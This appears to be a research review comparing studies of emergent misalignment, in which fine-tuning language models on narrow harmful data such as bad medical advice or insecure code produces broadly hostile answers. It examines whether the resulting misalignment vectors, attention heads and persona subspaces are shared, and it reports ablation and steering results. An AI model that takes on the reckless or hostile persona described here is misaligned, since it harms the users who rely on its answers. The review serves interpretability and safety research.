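Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can make it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Each fine-tuned model yields its own misalignment vector, and the question is whether these vectors have a large common part.

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on different narrow datasets develop similar misalignment vectors. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises the result as cosines above 0.8 between the models' difference-in-means vectors at all but four layers. Three vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.8 would have 87 per cent of their squared length in the mean, compared with 33 per cent for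 unrelated ones. Removing one model's direction from two others also eliminated 78 and 90 per cent of their misalignment. However, all the models were fine-tuned from the same original, so they began with the same internal representations.

The convergence may extend to individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5 3B on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked 368 heads by how much each contributed to the misalignment direction, and three heads were in the top five for all three models. Restoring each model's top five heads to their original behaviour reduced misaligned answers more than restoring random heads from the same layers.

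| Training data | Misaligned answers | With top five heads restored | With random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The overlap among the top heads is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because Haseeb and Tahir estimated all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, written by the medical model. Anything particular to those answers would affect all three directions. The reductions in misaligned answers are stronger evidence, though they come from only nine prompts.

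Nadaf tested whether the shared structure exists before the harmful fine-tuning. He ran Qwen2.5 14B, before this fine-tuning, on the same answers after two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful. The differences in activations between the two descriptions gave a four-dimensional "persona subspace" for each of four subject areas. These subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, hundreds of times more than random ones. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.80, so the persona overlap isn't remarkable in itself. But most of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace.

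The interventions are more persuasive. When Nadaf kept the persona subspace out of the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona direction to the untouched model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 per cent, but a random vector of equal length had no such effect. The persona direction overlapped with the assistant direction, but removing that overlap did not change the fine-tuning result.

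The model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour without the subspace, and its score for following the bad training examples fell from 0.902 to zero. The subspace may therefore be necessary for giving reckless advice at all. That would explain why removing it stops the behaviour from spreading, but not why the behaviour normally spreads. When Nadaf instead removed the subspace after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by only 36 per cent. The experiments used a single model that had already received instruction training, so they don't show when the subspace first appears.

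### Evidence for several directions

The convergence weakens when the training data vary more. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) included models trained on insecure code, on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and on advice rewritten as computer code. The table gives average cosines across layers.

| Model | Training datasets compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
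| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The vectors for medical advice and aesthetic preferences are more alike than the vectors for medical advice in two different formats, even though the two topics have little content in common. The high cosine similarities may therefore depend partly on the conversational format of the data. If models trained on code also include more code in their misaligned answers, their vectors would differ from the others for a reason unrelated to the models' motives or values.

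The two directions also had different effects on behaviour. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28 per cent. Li and colleagues treat this as evidence against a universal direction. Removing a random direction as a control would show how much of the increase came from general disruption to the model.

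A draft analysis posted on an online forum goes further and argues for independent mechanisms. It compares six vectors from fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B: two from medical advice, and one each from financial advice, dangerous sports advice, profanity and malicious answers. The cosine similarity was 0.85 between the two medical vectors, 0.75 between the finance and sports vectors, 0.41 between the profanity and malicious-answer vectors, and −0.24 between the medical and profanity vectors.

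The first principal component held 48.5 per cent of the variance and describes a contrast between groups. In the draft, the medical vectors are at one end of the component, profanity and malice are at the other, and finance and sports are near the middle. A share this large could suggest a dominant common part, but separate groups can also produce it. For example, if three pairs of vectors are identical within each pair and at right angles between pairs, all six lie in a plane after centring and vary equally in two directions, so the first component holds 50 per cent of the variance.

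The average of the medical vectors and the average of the profanity and malicious vectors were 100 degrees apart (a cosine of −0.18), and the two groups shared 5.6 per cent of their variance. Chance would rarely produce a cosine that far from zero in 4,096 dimensions, so the groups are slightly opposed rather than strictly independent.

The draft is inconsistent about what this means. Its introduction describes a dominant shared component that explains 60 to 80 per cent of the similarity structure, while its results section rejects a shared core. The reported cosines fit the results section better, but they don't establish independent mechanisms, because vectors from each group also steered models in the other. The profanity and malicious vectors were 57 to 64 per cent effective on the models trained on bad advice, but vectors from those models were only 12 to 15 per cent effective on the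 profanity and malicious models.

### Can the findings be reconciled?

Differences between the original models can explain at most part of the conflict, because Li and colleagues found both high and low cosines within the same model. Differences in the training data explain more of it. Harmful advice on different subjects teaches similar behaviour in a similar format, whereas profanity and insecure code teach different behaviours. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) scored eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 training datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds they showed, and we wouldn't expect vectors for different behaviours to point in the same direction.

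Soligo and colleagues found that medical advice, finance and sports converge, but the draft separates medical advice from the other two, and the data don't explain why. The choice of original model and the choice of layer may both matter. Each vector in the draft came from the layer where it worked best, and these layers varied slightly. A direction can change from one layer to the next, so vectors for the same behaviour may look less alike if they come from different layers.

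The choice of baseline could add to the disagreement, because two groups using different baselines could get different cosine similarities from the same fine-tuned models. Subtracting the original model's activations keeps everything that fine-tuning changed, including a tendency to swear. Subtracting the fine-tuned model's activations on its own harmless answers would cancel the swearing if it also appears in those answers.

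A direct test would be to train a separate copy of the same model on each of these datasets, then build every vector at the same layer, from answers to the same questions, with both baselines. Steering the original model with the mean of these vectors, and then with each residual, would show whether the common part produces misalignment in general or only the kind learned from bad advice.
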